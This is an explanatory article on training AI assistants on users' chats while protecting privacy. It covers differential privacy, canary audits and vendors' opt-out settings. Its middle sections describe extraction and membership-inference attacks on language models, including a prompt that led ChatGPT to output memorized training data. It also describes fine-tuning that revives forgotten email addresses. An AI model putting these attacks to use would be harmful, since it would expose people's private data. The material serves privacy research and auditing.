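# Training AI assistants on private user interactions without exposing the users

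## Interaction traces and the ways a user can be exposed

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and the predictive keyboards on phones, run on language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers first train a model on general text and then improve it with material closer to the job it will do, some of the best of which comes from users. A person who asks a question, rejects the answer and approves the second try leaves a record of what the model got wrong and what would have been right. This record, called an interaction trace, also contains information about the person. Privacy-preserving training consists of methods for learning from many traces while trying to keep any one person's trace from getting out. Some of these methods are simple, such as consent forms and deletion rules. Others rely on cryptography or on a mathematical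 limit called differential privacy.

### What a trace contains

Marta, an invented user, bakes for a supermarket in a small town and has just learned that she has multiple sclerosis. She uploads a hospital letter to an assistant and asks for a note to her manager requesting later shifts. The draft opens with the diagnosis, so she asks for a shorter one that says "medical reasons" instead of naming the illness. She likes the second draft and presses the thumbs-up button. The assistant provider's servers now hold the hospital letter, her request, both drafts, her correction and her rating.

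For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), 300 people requested their own ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it. The files contained their conversations with times and model versions, the answers they had rated, and the PDFs and images they had uploaded. Health was the most common topic (10.1%), with finance close behind (9.4%). The donors produced 825,000 turns (a turn is one prompt and its answer), or about 2,750 per person. The study admitted only people with at least 100 conversations, so a typical user's record would be smaller.

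Users often disclose personal information to AI assistants, and they tend to do so early. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of them. The median user had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the messages, but an error of a few points would hardly change the conclusion.

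### Why developers want it

Developers can write test questions or have one model play the user while another answers, but they cannot easily invent how users phrase things, where the model fails them, or what they would have liked instead. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make this argument for Composer, the model behind the coding tool Cursor, saying that a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer. Cursor therefore uses users' reactions as a training signal and can release a new version about every five hours. In the company's own live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

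Corrections like Marta's are useful even without a rating. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show the model the original request and the user's next message, then recompute the probability of each word in the old answer. Training lowers the probability of words that the complaint made less likely and raises the probability of words that it made more likely. In Marta's case, the sentence naming her illness would become less likely. They trained on 14,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of how often a judge prefers its answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on the first test but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts.

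These are modest gains from a small amount of data, and the feedback is noisy. *WildReward* (2026), which mined the same collection for feedback, found that most follow-ups with a neutral tone were new requests and that some users complained when the model had rightly refused them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from users' conversation histories and plain-language feedback, but leaves privacy-preserving personalization to future work.

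### From a chat to a trained model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine the probability of each next word. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already capable model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. If the developer uses Marta's second draft as an example of a good answer, the software measures how far the model is from producing that text. It then computes the direction and strength of the adjustment to each parameter that would bring the model closer. This list of adjustments is the gradient. The developer averages the gradients of many examples, changes the parameters slightly to match, and repeats this thousands of times.

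A phone can do part of the training itself by taking a few such steps on the text it holds. It then sends back only the difference between the old and new parameters, called a model update. Nobody can read the update as text, but it may carry traces of the wording because the phone computed it from that text.

Learning from preferences uses pairs of answers, such as Marta's two drafts, of which she preferred the second. In the older method, the developer trains a separate reward model to score answers as people would, then trains the assistant to earn high scores while staying close to the original model. Direct preference optimization, now a standard method, doesn't use a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*,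 Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that the choice can be sensitive even when both texts are public. For example, someone who always picks one side's answer to political questions has revealed a political stance.

### Four points of exposure

Stored logs are the most obvious risk. An employee with access or an intruder can read Marta's conversation. Other people often get access too. Zaman and Garimella note that companies share chat logs with researchers, hold them under court orders and prepare them for advertising. Usually someone has removed the names first, but a language model could still guess most users' countries from the remaining text.

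Users can also be exposed at the server that collects data from their devices, a risk that matters most for keyboards. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trains models for its phone keyboard. In each round, hundreds to thousands of phones download the current model, train it on local typing and upload their updates, which the server averages. Anyone able to look inside the server before the averaging would see what a single phone had sent. Google forbids this through access rules and keeps no log of individual updates. For some models it adds secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, provided that the server and enough of the phones follow the protocol. A large assistant usually runs in a data centre, so Marta's text has to reach a server before she can get an answer. Exposure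 at that server differs from exposure in the stored log mostly in how long the text stays there.

The finished model can also expose Marta. If it has memorized her letter, a stranger who types a similar opening might receive the rest. Doing this on purpose is called an extraction attack, and researchers have made such attacks work on large language models.

An outsider may also learn something about a user without recovering any text. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a given text, or a given person's data, was in the training set. Learning that Marta used a general assistant reveals little, because a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT by July 2025, according to an OpenAI study that Karnam and colleagues cite. But if a hospital fine-tuned the model on messages from its multiple sclerosis patients, learning that hers were included would reveal that she has the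 disease.

In *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for practitioners, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) divide the same path more finely, into six levels from the raw data to the model's predictions. At the early levels, they emphasize restricting access. Differential privacy matters most for the final model and its predictions, since outsiders see these in normal use.

| Point of exposure | Protections that address it | Protections that leave it open |
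|---|---|---|
| Staff or intruders read stored logs | Keeping text on the device (federated learning); strict access and early deletion; sealed server hardware; removing identifiers, in part | Differential privacy applied only during training |
| The server sees what one device sends | Secure aggregation; sealed server hardware; strong noise added on the device | Federated learning alone; noise that the server adds afterwards |
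| The model repeats training text | Differential privacy in training; synthetic data made under differential privacy; removing identifiers and duplicate texts, in part | Secure aggregation and sealed hardware alone |
| An outsider infers that someone's data was used | Differential privacy in training, with a small budget; synthetic data made under it | Removing names; secure aggregation and sealed hardware alone |

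Consent has no row because it determines earlier whether Marta's trace enters the process at all. The table also shows why developers combine protections. A company can train with strong differential privacy and still have every conversation stolen in a break-in. Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge this gap in any scheme where users trust a central developer with their raw data.

### What differential privacy promises

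Imagine that the developer trains the model twice, once with Marta's data and once without. Training involves chance, so each version of the dataset leads to a spread of possible models. Differential privacy (DP) requires the two spreads to be so similar that nobody can tell with confidence, from the finished model, which dataset the developer used. The usual form is (epsilon, delta)-DP:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

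Here A is the training procedure, including its randomness, and Pr means probability. D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record. S is any set of possible outcomes, for instance all the models that would complete Marta's letter correctly. The number e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) caps the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. The inequality has to hold whichever of the two datasets comes first.

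The blogger Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, explains differential privacy with an old survey trick. Each person is asked whether they use illegal drugs and secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let the second coin decide between yes and no. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and epsilon is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. A single yes doesn't prove that someone uses drugs, but with a thousand answers the surveyor can subtract the expected effect of the coins and estimate the true share of users. Similarly, when training a model, the developer clips each contribution to a fixed maximum size and adds enough random noise to obscure a contribution of that size.

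*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) treats delta as a failure probability that should be tiny, say one in a million or less. The formula alone would permit a procedure that completely exposes a person with probability delta. Among n people, such a procedure would be expected to expose up to n × δ, so Ponomareva and colleagues want delta far below 1/n. With the bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise that most developers use, failure is gradual rather than total, because a somewhat larger epsilon holds where the stated one does not.

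Epsilon limits how much an observer's suspicion can grow. Suppose that delta is zero and an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that Marta's data was in the training set, which is odds of 1 to 99. Whatever the observer then sees of the model, DP allows those odds to grow by at most a factor of e^ε. The probability can therefore rise to at most about 2.7% at epsilon 1, 60% at epsilon 5, and almost 99% at epsilon 9, where the factor is about 8,100. An epsilon of 9 is realistic, since Ponomareva and colleagues list 8.9 for the first Google keyboard model with a published guarantee. In *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) showed that the guarantee can also be understood through an observer's inferences when delta is not zero, however much outside knowledge the observer has.

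The 99% is a worst-case bound. To reach it, an observer would have to know every record in the dataset except Marta's, and the training run would have to produce an unusually revealing result. Most real attackers know far less, and they want to learn more, such as the text of a letter they have never seen. Ponomareva and colleagues cite experiments in which training with epsilons in the hundreds or even far higher, too high for a meaningful formal guarantee, still made models reproduce much less of their training text. But they also cite attacks that came close to the bound when researchers gave the attackers as much knowledge as the definition assumes, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on those experiments. In their guide, they call an epsilon of 1 or less strong and anything up to 10 reasonable. Above 10, they call for further evidence, such as tests with real attacks, before a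 developer treats the data as anonymous.

Differential privacy does not prevent some inferences at any epsilon. If the model learns from thousands of people that requests for later shifts often follow a diagnosis, someone who knows Marta made such a request can infer that she may have been diagnosed, even if she never used the assistant.

### The privacy unit

The definition applies to one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record, which is called the privacy unit. It can be a single message, one rating, everything on one device, or everything from one user, and the same epsilon gives very different protection for each. If the unit is a message, the guarantee applies to each of Marta's messages separately, but not to the diagnosis she mentions in twenty of them. Zhang and colleagues chose the user as the unit for Gboard because one person contributes many examples.

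A developer can convert a privacy guarantee for single examples into one for users, but the result is much weaker. With k examples per user, epsilon is multiplied by k, and delta grows by an even larger factor. In a case that Ponomareva and colleagues work through, with at most 20 examples per user, an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10^-24 per example become an epsilon of 40 and a delta of about 5 in a million per user. The ChatGPT donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues averaged about 2,750 turns each. For a donor with that many turns, an epsilon of 1 per turn would become 2,750, which is too large to give any meaningful formal guarantee.

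Even a user-level guarantee covers only what Marta typed herself. If her sister asks the assistant about Marta's illness, those messages belong to the sister's record.

A smaller problem is that "differ in one record" has two meanings. Some developers compare datasets with and without the record, while others replace it with a different one, and at the same epsilon the second guarantee is roughly twice as strong. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, uses a pyramid to arrange the factors that a buyer or auditor should check, and lists common hazards.

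### Counting the budget in rho

Training consists of many noisy steps, and every step that draws on Marta's data uses up some of her privacy budget. The simplest rule is to add the epsilons, so a hundred steps at 0.1 come to 10. This sum is too high because it assumes the most revealing outcome at every step. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) proposes zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a measure with a single parameter, rho (ρ), that accounts for how more and less revealing outcomes average out over many steps. It is based on the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the observed outcome was with Marta's data than without it. Roughly, zCDP requires this loss to be no worse than a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. As with epsilon, a smaller rho means stronger protection, and the rhos of successive steps add up.

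A developer who knows rho can pick any delta and compute an epsilon, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

A step with epsilon 0.1 has a rho of at most 0.005 (half of epsilon squared). The hundred steps then have a total rho of at most 0.5, and for a delta of one in a million the formula gives an epsilon of about 5.8 instead of 10. Tighter conversions give somewhat smaller values, such as about 5.2 with a sharper formula that Steinke proves. These improvements come from the accounting alone, with no change to the training or the noise.

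Each rho therefore corresponds to a curve of epsilon and delta pairs. Most publications report only one pair, which *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) criticizes as an incomplete description of the protection. Two published epsilons are comparable only if they use the same delta, privacy unit and rule for what counts as a difference of one record.

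## How trained models give back what users wrote

Epsilon and rho limit what a trained model could reveal in the worst case. To measure what models reveal in practice, researchers attack them, or plant invented secrets in the training data and check whether the trained model reveals them. Both tests examine only the finished model, unlike attempts to reconstruct text from the updates that phones send during training.

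### Why models store rare text

A model can predict most words in its training text at least partly from patterns that many texts share, such as grammar, stock phrases and the usual layout of a hospital letter. The patient number on Marta's letter follows no such pattern, so the model can learn to predict it only by storing it.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, showed that even a small model can reveal a number from a single sentence in its training data. They added one sentence with a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on it. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model filled in the rest of the number. The model was too small to hold the whole collection word for word. Overlong training can't explain the result either, because they stopped training when the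 model was best at predicting unseen text.

An experiment in *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the cause. The researchers invented files on job applicants and computed a "portal number" for each applicant from details in the file, using a rule they never stated. They then trained models to produce these numbers. The models learned the rule when it was simple and memorized almost nothing, but when it was too hard to find, they memorized which number went with each applicant's name and ID.

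The same researchers also varied how the models were trained. Memorization kept rising until a model had made about ten times as many passes over the data as it needed to best predict unseen text. Higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) and smaller datasets also increased it. Developers usually stop training when predictions on unseen text stop improving, which prevents much of the memorization but helps least with rare secrets. In one test, 20 of 2,000 examples had answers that no model could work out. The model kept improving on the other 1,980 for several more passes, and each pass gave it another chance to memorize the 20. It memorized them far more strongly than when it trained on those 20 alone. A model could memorize a diagnosis that appears among thousands of ordinary requests for help with emails in much the same way.

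The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models memorize more of the general text used in their first phase of training. In fine-tuning, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when each model's training stopped at its own best point.

### Planting canaries

*The Secret Sharer* also introduced the standard test for memorization. An auditor writes a sentence with a gap, such as "My access code is ____", fills the gap with a random code and adds the sentence to the training data. Such an invented secret is a canary. After training, the auditor ranks every possible code by the probability that the model gives it in that sentence, and computes:

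exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the planted one)

Suppose the code has four digits and the auditor planted 4071. There are 10,000 possible codes, and log2(10,000) is 13.29. If the model ranks 4071 first, the exposure is 13.29 − 0 = 13.29, the highest possible value. If it ranks 4071 in 100th place, the exposure is 13.29 − 6.64, or about 6.6. An attacker who guesses in the model's order needs 100 tries, while random guessing would take about 5,000 on average. A rank of 5,000 gives an exposure of 1, which is typical for a code the model has never seen. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses the attacker needs.

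A secret can have high exposure even if the model's top suggestions don't reveal it. In one of the original experiments, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion and was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up. The number started with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0. Accepting the model's top suggestion for each digit would therefore have missed the number, though a more thorough search would have found it.

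Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, which finishes sentences in Gmail and learned from the emails of millions of users. The model did not measurably memorize a canary that appeared once among a billion sequences. A canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, meaning that only about one random phrase in a thousand ranked as high. Memorization takes fewer repetitions in smaller datasets. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorized a canary after four appearances.

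*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from OpenAI, showed that repetition is only part of the explanation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to sort bank customers' queries. They planted 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. When the customer's message also contained the code, the model learned to copy it from the message. Even after 64 appearances, the median exposure was below 1.2, close to chance, when the code was hidden at test time. When the researchers masked the code in the message but left it in the answer, the median reached the maximum of 13.29 within 16 appearances.

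Cleaning chat logs before training could therefore increase memorization if the filter masks a detail on only one side of a conversation. Suppose it removes "multiple sclerosis" from Marta's request but misses it in the assistant's first draft. A model trained on that draft can't copy the diagnosis from the request, so it has to learn to supply it.

Exposure also depended on when canaries appeared in training and how often other canaries appeared. With a constant learning rate, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they came early in training and 13.29 if they came late. With a learning rate that shrank over time, as is common, late canaries scored only 1.32. Canaries that appeared four times scored 3.36 when all canaries appeared equally often, but reached the maximum when others in the same run appeared more often. A rule such as "text that appears fewer than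 five times is safe" therefore can't be applied from one training run to another.

### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of real training text, word for word, from GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on public web pages. Each passage came from just one document in the training data. They recovered more from larger versions of the model than from smaller ones.

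Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that the earlier team had confirmed only about 600 passages, or 0.00001% of the training data, mainly because it had to check each one by hand with a web search. By checking automatically against the actual training data, Nasr and colleagues obtained between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct passages from each of nine open models. Each passage was 50 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each model had generated a billion tokens.

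The older attack, which the team adapted for ChatGPT, was much less effective there. Only 0.02% of the output from the model gpt-3.5-turbo matched known web text. The team then found an unusual type of request that made the model drop its conversational style, and $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized details such as phone numbers and email addresses. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried. The team gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. Because the passages came from the web, the experiment showed that a popular assistant could repeat its training data, but not that it repeated users' conversations.

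### What models repeat from later training

Users' chats are most useful in the later stages of training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the data from those stages a model reproduces. The researchers used OLMo 2, whose developers publish all of its training data, including 939,000 fine-tuning examples. They had the model generate up to a million texts in the style of a conversation and searched the fine-tuning data for the closest match to each.

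The usual measure, which counts changed characters, found almost no matching text. A measure that compares meaning found at least ten times as much. In one example, the model reproduced a maths question with the same problem, answer and explanation but different wrong options. The tenfold figure therefore applies to the gist of a text. An output that described Marta's illness and job in new words would still expose her, but a patient number with two wrong digits would not identify her.

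The team also studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. Cursor uses this kind of training to learn from programmers' reactions. The model isn't directly rewarded for repeating the questions, yet a model called Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of it generating some questions rose from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000.

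Extracted data can also spread to other models. When Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller OLMo model on 930,000 extracted examples, it came close to the original on most benchmarks, though its score for following instructions fell from 0.66 to 0.50. Companies often train one model on the output of another, which could pass a user's text from the first model to the second.

The attack depends on controlling how a conversation is formatted, which closed products don't allow. OpenAI's canary experiments also used open models, so neither study measures how much a current closed assistant would reveal.

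### Recognizing a person

An attacker can test whether a person's messages were in the training data without having those messages. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses a few other texts by the same person. For each text, the attacker divides the probability the fine-tuned model gives it by the probability the model gave it before fine-tuning. If the average ratio is high, the model has probably learned to predict this person's way of writing.

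The researchers measured success by how often a random person from the training data scored higher than a random person outside it, so 50% is pure chance. They fine-tuned a small model with 125 million parameters on three collections:

| Training data | Number of "users" | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 136 senders | 88% |
| News articles | 2,839 websites | 66% |
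| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 56% |

The Enron senders were easiest to recognize because each supplied a large share of the data and their emails contained names and signatures. With a single email per person, the result was already 73%. A model ten times larger was no more vulnerable on the news articles.

Even a small habit, such as using an email signature, can expose a user. When the researchers added the same ten-token phrase to all of a Reddit user's comments, the attack's success rate rose from 56% to 65%. Limiting how much each person contributes lowered the rate. For news sources with a planted phrase, cutting the number of articles per source from 100 to five reduced it from 77% to almost chance. A company with many users can accept such a limit more easily than a hospital with few patients. Stopping training early hardly helped, since on the news articles the attack reached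 95% of its final strength in the first 5% of training.

The researchers also applied differential privacy to the Enron emails, with a single email as the privacy unit. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 65% at an epsilon of 2, and to 68% even at an epsilon of 32. When the attack was set to wrongly flag only 1% of outsiders, the share of participants it identified rose from 4.4% to 8.8%. Those percentages correspond to three and six people out of 68, so the increase may well be chance. The remaining 65% success rate is to be expected when the privacy unit is a single email, because the attack looks for what a person's emails have in common. Differential privacy also made the model much worse. Even at an epsilon of 32, it predicted unseen emails less well than a model trained without differential privacy did after a third of one pass through the training data.

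### Comparing defences in fine-tuning

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compares four defences on real medical records. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans the models had to write. To test for memorization, the researchers gave a model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter, and counted how often it produced the right name.

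Differential privacy and a regularizer both act during fine-tuning. The regularizer alternates normal training steps with steps that discourage the model from predicting names. Unlearning happens after fine-tuning and lowers the probability of a chosen set of names, which did not include the names in the test. The fourth defence uses direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the masked version of a passage over the original.

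| Training | Names recovered, 1B model | Names recovered, 8B model | Task score, 1B and 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25 | 83 | 0.52 and 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91 | 48 | 0.71 and 0.74 |
| Differential privacy (epsilon 6) | 30 | 50 | 0.70 and 0.72 |
| Unlearning | 31 | 51 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Regularizer | 6,841 | not tested | 0.68 |
| Preference optimization | 31 | 3 | 0.71 and 0.70 |

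(1B and 8B stand for one and eight billion parameters. The counts include repeated recoveries of the same name.)

The first row is the baseline for the others. The original models had presumably never seen these private records, so their 25 and 83 correct names must be mostly lucky guesses at common names. For the small model, three of the defences brought the count down from 91 to near the baseline, but the 91 came from a single training run. Over several runs, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 46 and the same three defences 27 to 31. The number of distinct names barely changed, at about 14 without a defence and 13 to 14 with one. The regularizer made the leakage much worse, which the researchers attribute to its conflicting goals.

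On the larger model, only preference optimization made a difference. Its count of 3 is far below what guessing achieves, which suggests that the model learned to avoid names in general. Avoiding names is useful, but the model may still store them.

In these records, the number of times a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. The canary studies varied only repetition, but real names also differ in the text around them and in how much they help with the task. Counting repetitions is therefore a poor way to find the people most at risk.

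*TRAP*, the study with the job applicants, proposes a fifth defence. The developer splits the data in half and trains a reference model on one half. The developer then trains the main model on the other half, penalising it whenever it gives a word a higher probability than the reference model does. This penalises details found in only one person's record but not patterns found in both halves. Nobody has to mark the sensitive words in advance.

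Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested the penalty on student essays, invented job applications and clinical cases, and compared it with differential privacy and more than a dozen other methods. The penalty removed most of the memorization with little harm to the model's performance. In the mixture with 20 secrets among 2,000 examples, it reduced memorization to near the level of an untrained model, while predictions on unseen text barely got worse. Differential privacy reached that level only by losing most of the gains from fine-tuning.

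That is a much larger loss than the one or two points in the hospital study. Part of the difference may come from the measures used, since Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the probability of the exact words and Szep and colleagues scored how close a plan was in meaning to the doctor's. The new penalty has no mathematical guarantee, and its inventors have not tested it against attackers who adapt to it. It also leaves half the data out of the main model's training.

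### When an attack fails

Membership inference often does little better than guessing on large models. A single text among billions, seen once or a few times, changes the model very little, and many texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. The results for Reddit (56%) and for the one-in-a-billion canary in Smart Compose are consistent with this. The risk from this kind of attack is probably small for an average user who contributes only a few messages to a huge dataset.

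Averages can hide the people who are most exposed, though. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues, published in *Nature*. The attack barely beat chance across all patients, but it was almost perfectly accurate for some, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

A failed extraction attack is even weaker evidence. ChatGPT looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model until Nasr and colleagues changed how they prompted it. In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024), Yash More found that attackers could extract different passages by slightly changing a prompt or by using a smaller or earlier version of the model. Combining several attacks could extract up to twice as much text, even from models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

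Information that a model seems to have lost can also come back. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with names and email addresses from Enron. Their main model, a version of GPT-2, had learned the pairs and then trained on unrelated text, after which it could still give 42 of 100 test addresses. When the researchers fine-tuned it further on its own guesses, without supplying any real addresses, the number rose to 63. The number still reached 57 when the guesses were about entirely different people. When they applied the same adjustments to a copy that had never seen the 100 addresses, it stayed at 13, roughly the number that can be worked out from people's names.

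Across six models, the gain was between 6 and 21 addresses. The method needs a copy of the model that the attacker can fine-tune. It did little for random pairings of names and secrets, and almost nothing after the researchers had trained the model to unlearn the addresses. So the danger is greatest when the information has some structure and the released model was later trained on other material but not trained to unlearn that information. Testing such a model only on the day of its release would miss this danger.

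### Lower and upper bounds

A successful attack gives a lower bound on how much a model leaks, while differential privacy gives an upper bound that holds against any attack. Canaries connect the two because the auditor knows exactly how a model would behave without them. If a four-digit code is chosen at random and left out of training, the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking it first among all possible codes. If training satisfies differential privacy, adding the code once can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, ignoring the tiny delta. At an epsilon of 2, the planted code can rank first in at most about 7 of 10,000 training runs.

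The auditor can also use the inequality to calculate a minimum value of epsilon from test results. Suppose that the planted code comes first in half of many training runs. Its probability of coming first has then grown by a factor of 5,000, so epsilon must be at least ln(5,000), or about 8.5. If the developer had promised an epsilon of 2, the proof or the software would have to contain a mistake. Finding such mistakes is the main practical use of these audits, because an error in the software that adds the noise may not show up anywhere else.

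If the privacy unit is one record and the auditor plants 16 copies of a canary, the guarantee allows 16 times the epsilon, so the same result would show only that epsilon is at least 8.5/16, or about 0.5. Hundreds of training runs are too expensive for a large model, so auditors usually plant many canaries in one run and use more complicated statistics. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that adding more canaries doesn't always give a tighter estimate.

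The lower bound holds only for the canaries and attacks that the auditor tried, and the true leakage lies between that bound and the guarantee. For a model trained without differential privacy, there is no upper bound, and low exposure means only that one test found little leakage. *The Secret Sharer* shows how the two approaches work together. Its canaries showed that early stopping and another common remedy were not enough, and that only differentially private training removed the problem completely, though it somewhat reduced accuracy. The OpenAI team recommends running each audit with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, and reporting when in training the canaries appeared.

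## What users are asked and what they agree to

A model can repeat Marta's hospital letter only if the letter was in its training data. That depends first on an account setting she may never have opened. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, so anyone who objects has to opt out.

### The settings in late 2026

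The table covers adults with personal accounts. Most entries come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Microsoft's help pages. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) supplies the details on Meta and on OpenAI's human reviewers, based on policies in force in May 2025.

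| Assistant | Training on chats | Where to change it | How long the company keeps chats | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Some chats, for training |
| Claude | New users choose at sign-up | Privacy Settings | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Chats flagged for safety |
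| Gemini | On by default | Gemini Apps Activity, "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless changed; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years if reviewed | Some chats |
| Copilot | On by default in most countries | Privacy, "Training on conversation activity" | 18 months | Some chats, with no opt-out |
| Meta AI | On by default | Objection form in the EU | As long as Meta needs them | Contract workers have read some |

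*Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) reports that the anoni.net community rechecked Google's help pages on November 8 and found the same default. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta offered no opt-out outside Europe and Brazil, though users could delete their chats with the assistant to keep them out of future training.

Unlike personal accounts, business accounts are excluded from training by default. OpenAI doesn't train on text from its business, education and healthcare workspaces unless the customer opts in, and Microsoft excludes people who sign in with an organisation's account. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity and found that none of them treated paying individuals differently from free users in this respect. Marta's letter would therefore be less likely to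 be used for training if she used the supermarket's account, although her employer might then be able to see it.

Opting out also covers less than a user might expect. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it applies only to new conversations, and rating an answer can reverse it for a whole chat. If Marta had opted out before pressing the thumbs-up button, OpenAI could still train on the entire conversation, including the first draft with her diagnosis. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user rates an answer, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's email address, and may train on it. Feedback to Google can include the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them, even with Keep Activity off.

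Some uses of conversations have a separate opt-out setting, and others have none. OpenAI has separate controls for voice chats and for the working environments of Codex, its coding agent. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, regardless of the user's setting, which it justifies as a safeguard against cyber misuse. Microsoft warns that opting out of training doesn't stop it from using conversations for general product improvement or advertising.

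Google users who opt out of training lose features. Turning off Keep Activity stops Gemini from saving new chats to the user's history, cuts its access to Gmail and Drive, and disables its agent. OpenAI lets users who opt out keep their history and connected apps, so tying these features to training is Google's choice and not a technical necessity.

Microsoft's public statements conflict. Its Copilot FAQ lists conversations as training data unless the user opts out, but on another page, Microsoft (2026) promises not to train its "foundational models" on prompts, files or chat history unless the user explicitly opts in. Both statements can be true only if "foundational models" is a narrower category than the FAQ's "generative AI models", and users have no way of knowing whether it is. The FAQ is the safer guide because it is more detailed and matches the switch in the product.

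### Six developers' written policies

King and colleagues studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy, following its links, and opening new accounts to find documents linked from the sign-up screens and settings. They sorted the contents by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

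All six companies appeared to train on chats by default. For Amazon, the evidence was a notice in the chat window, because its written policies didn't mention AI training. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Four of the six appeared to train on teenagers' chats, though Google did so only if the teenager opted in. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from users' chats before training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta now also describe some filtering or de-identification, but none of them publishes how much personal information gets through.

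Human review is a risk even when a company removes the account name. King and colleagues also cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing Meta's chats. The workers regularly saw identifying details, and the journalists identified at least one user from the material.

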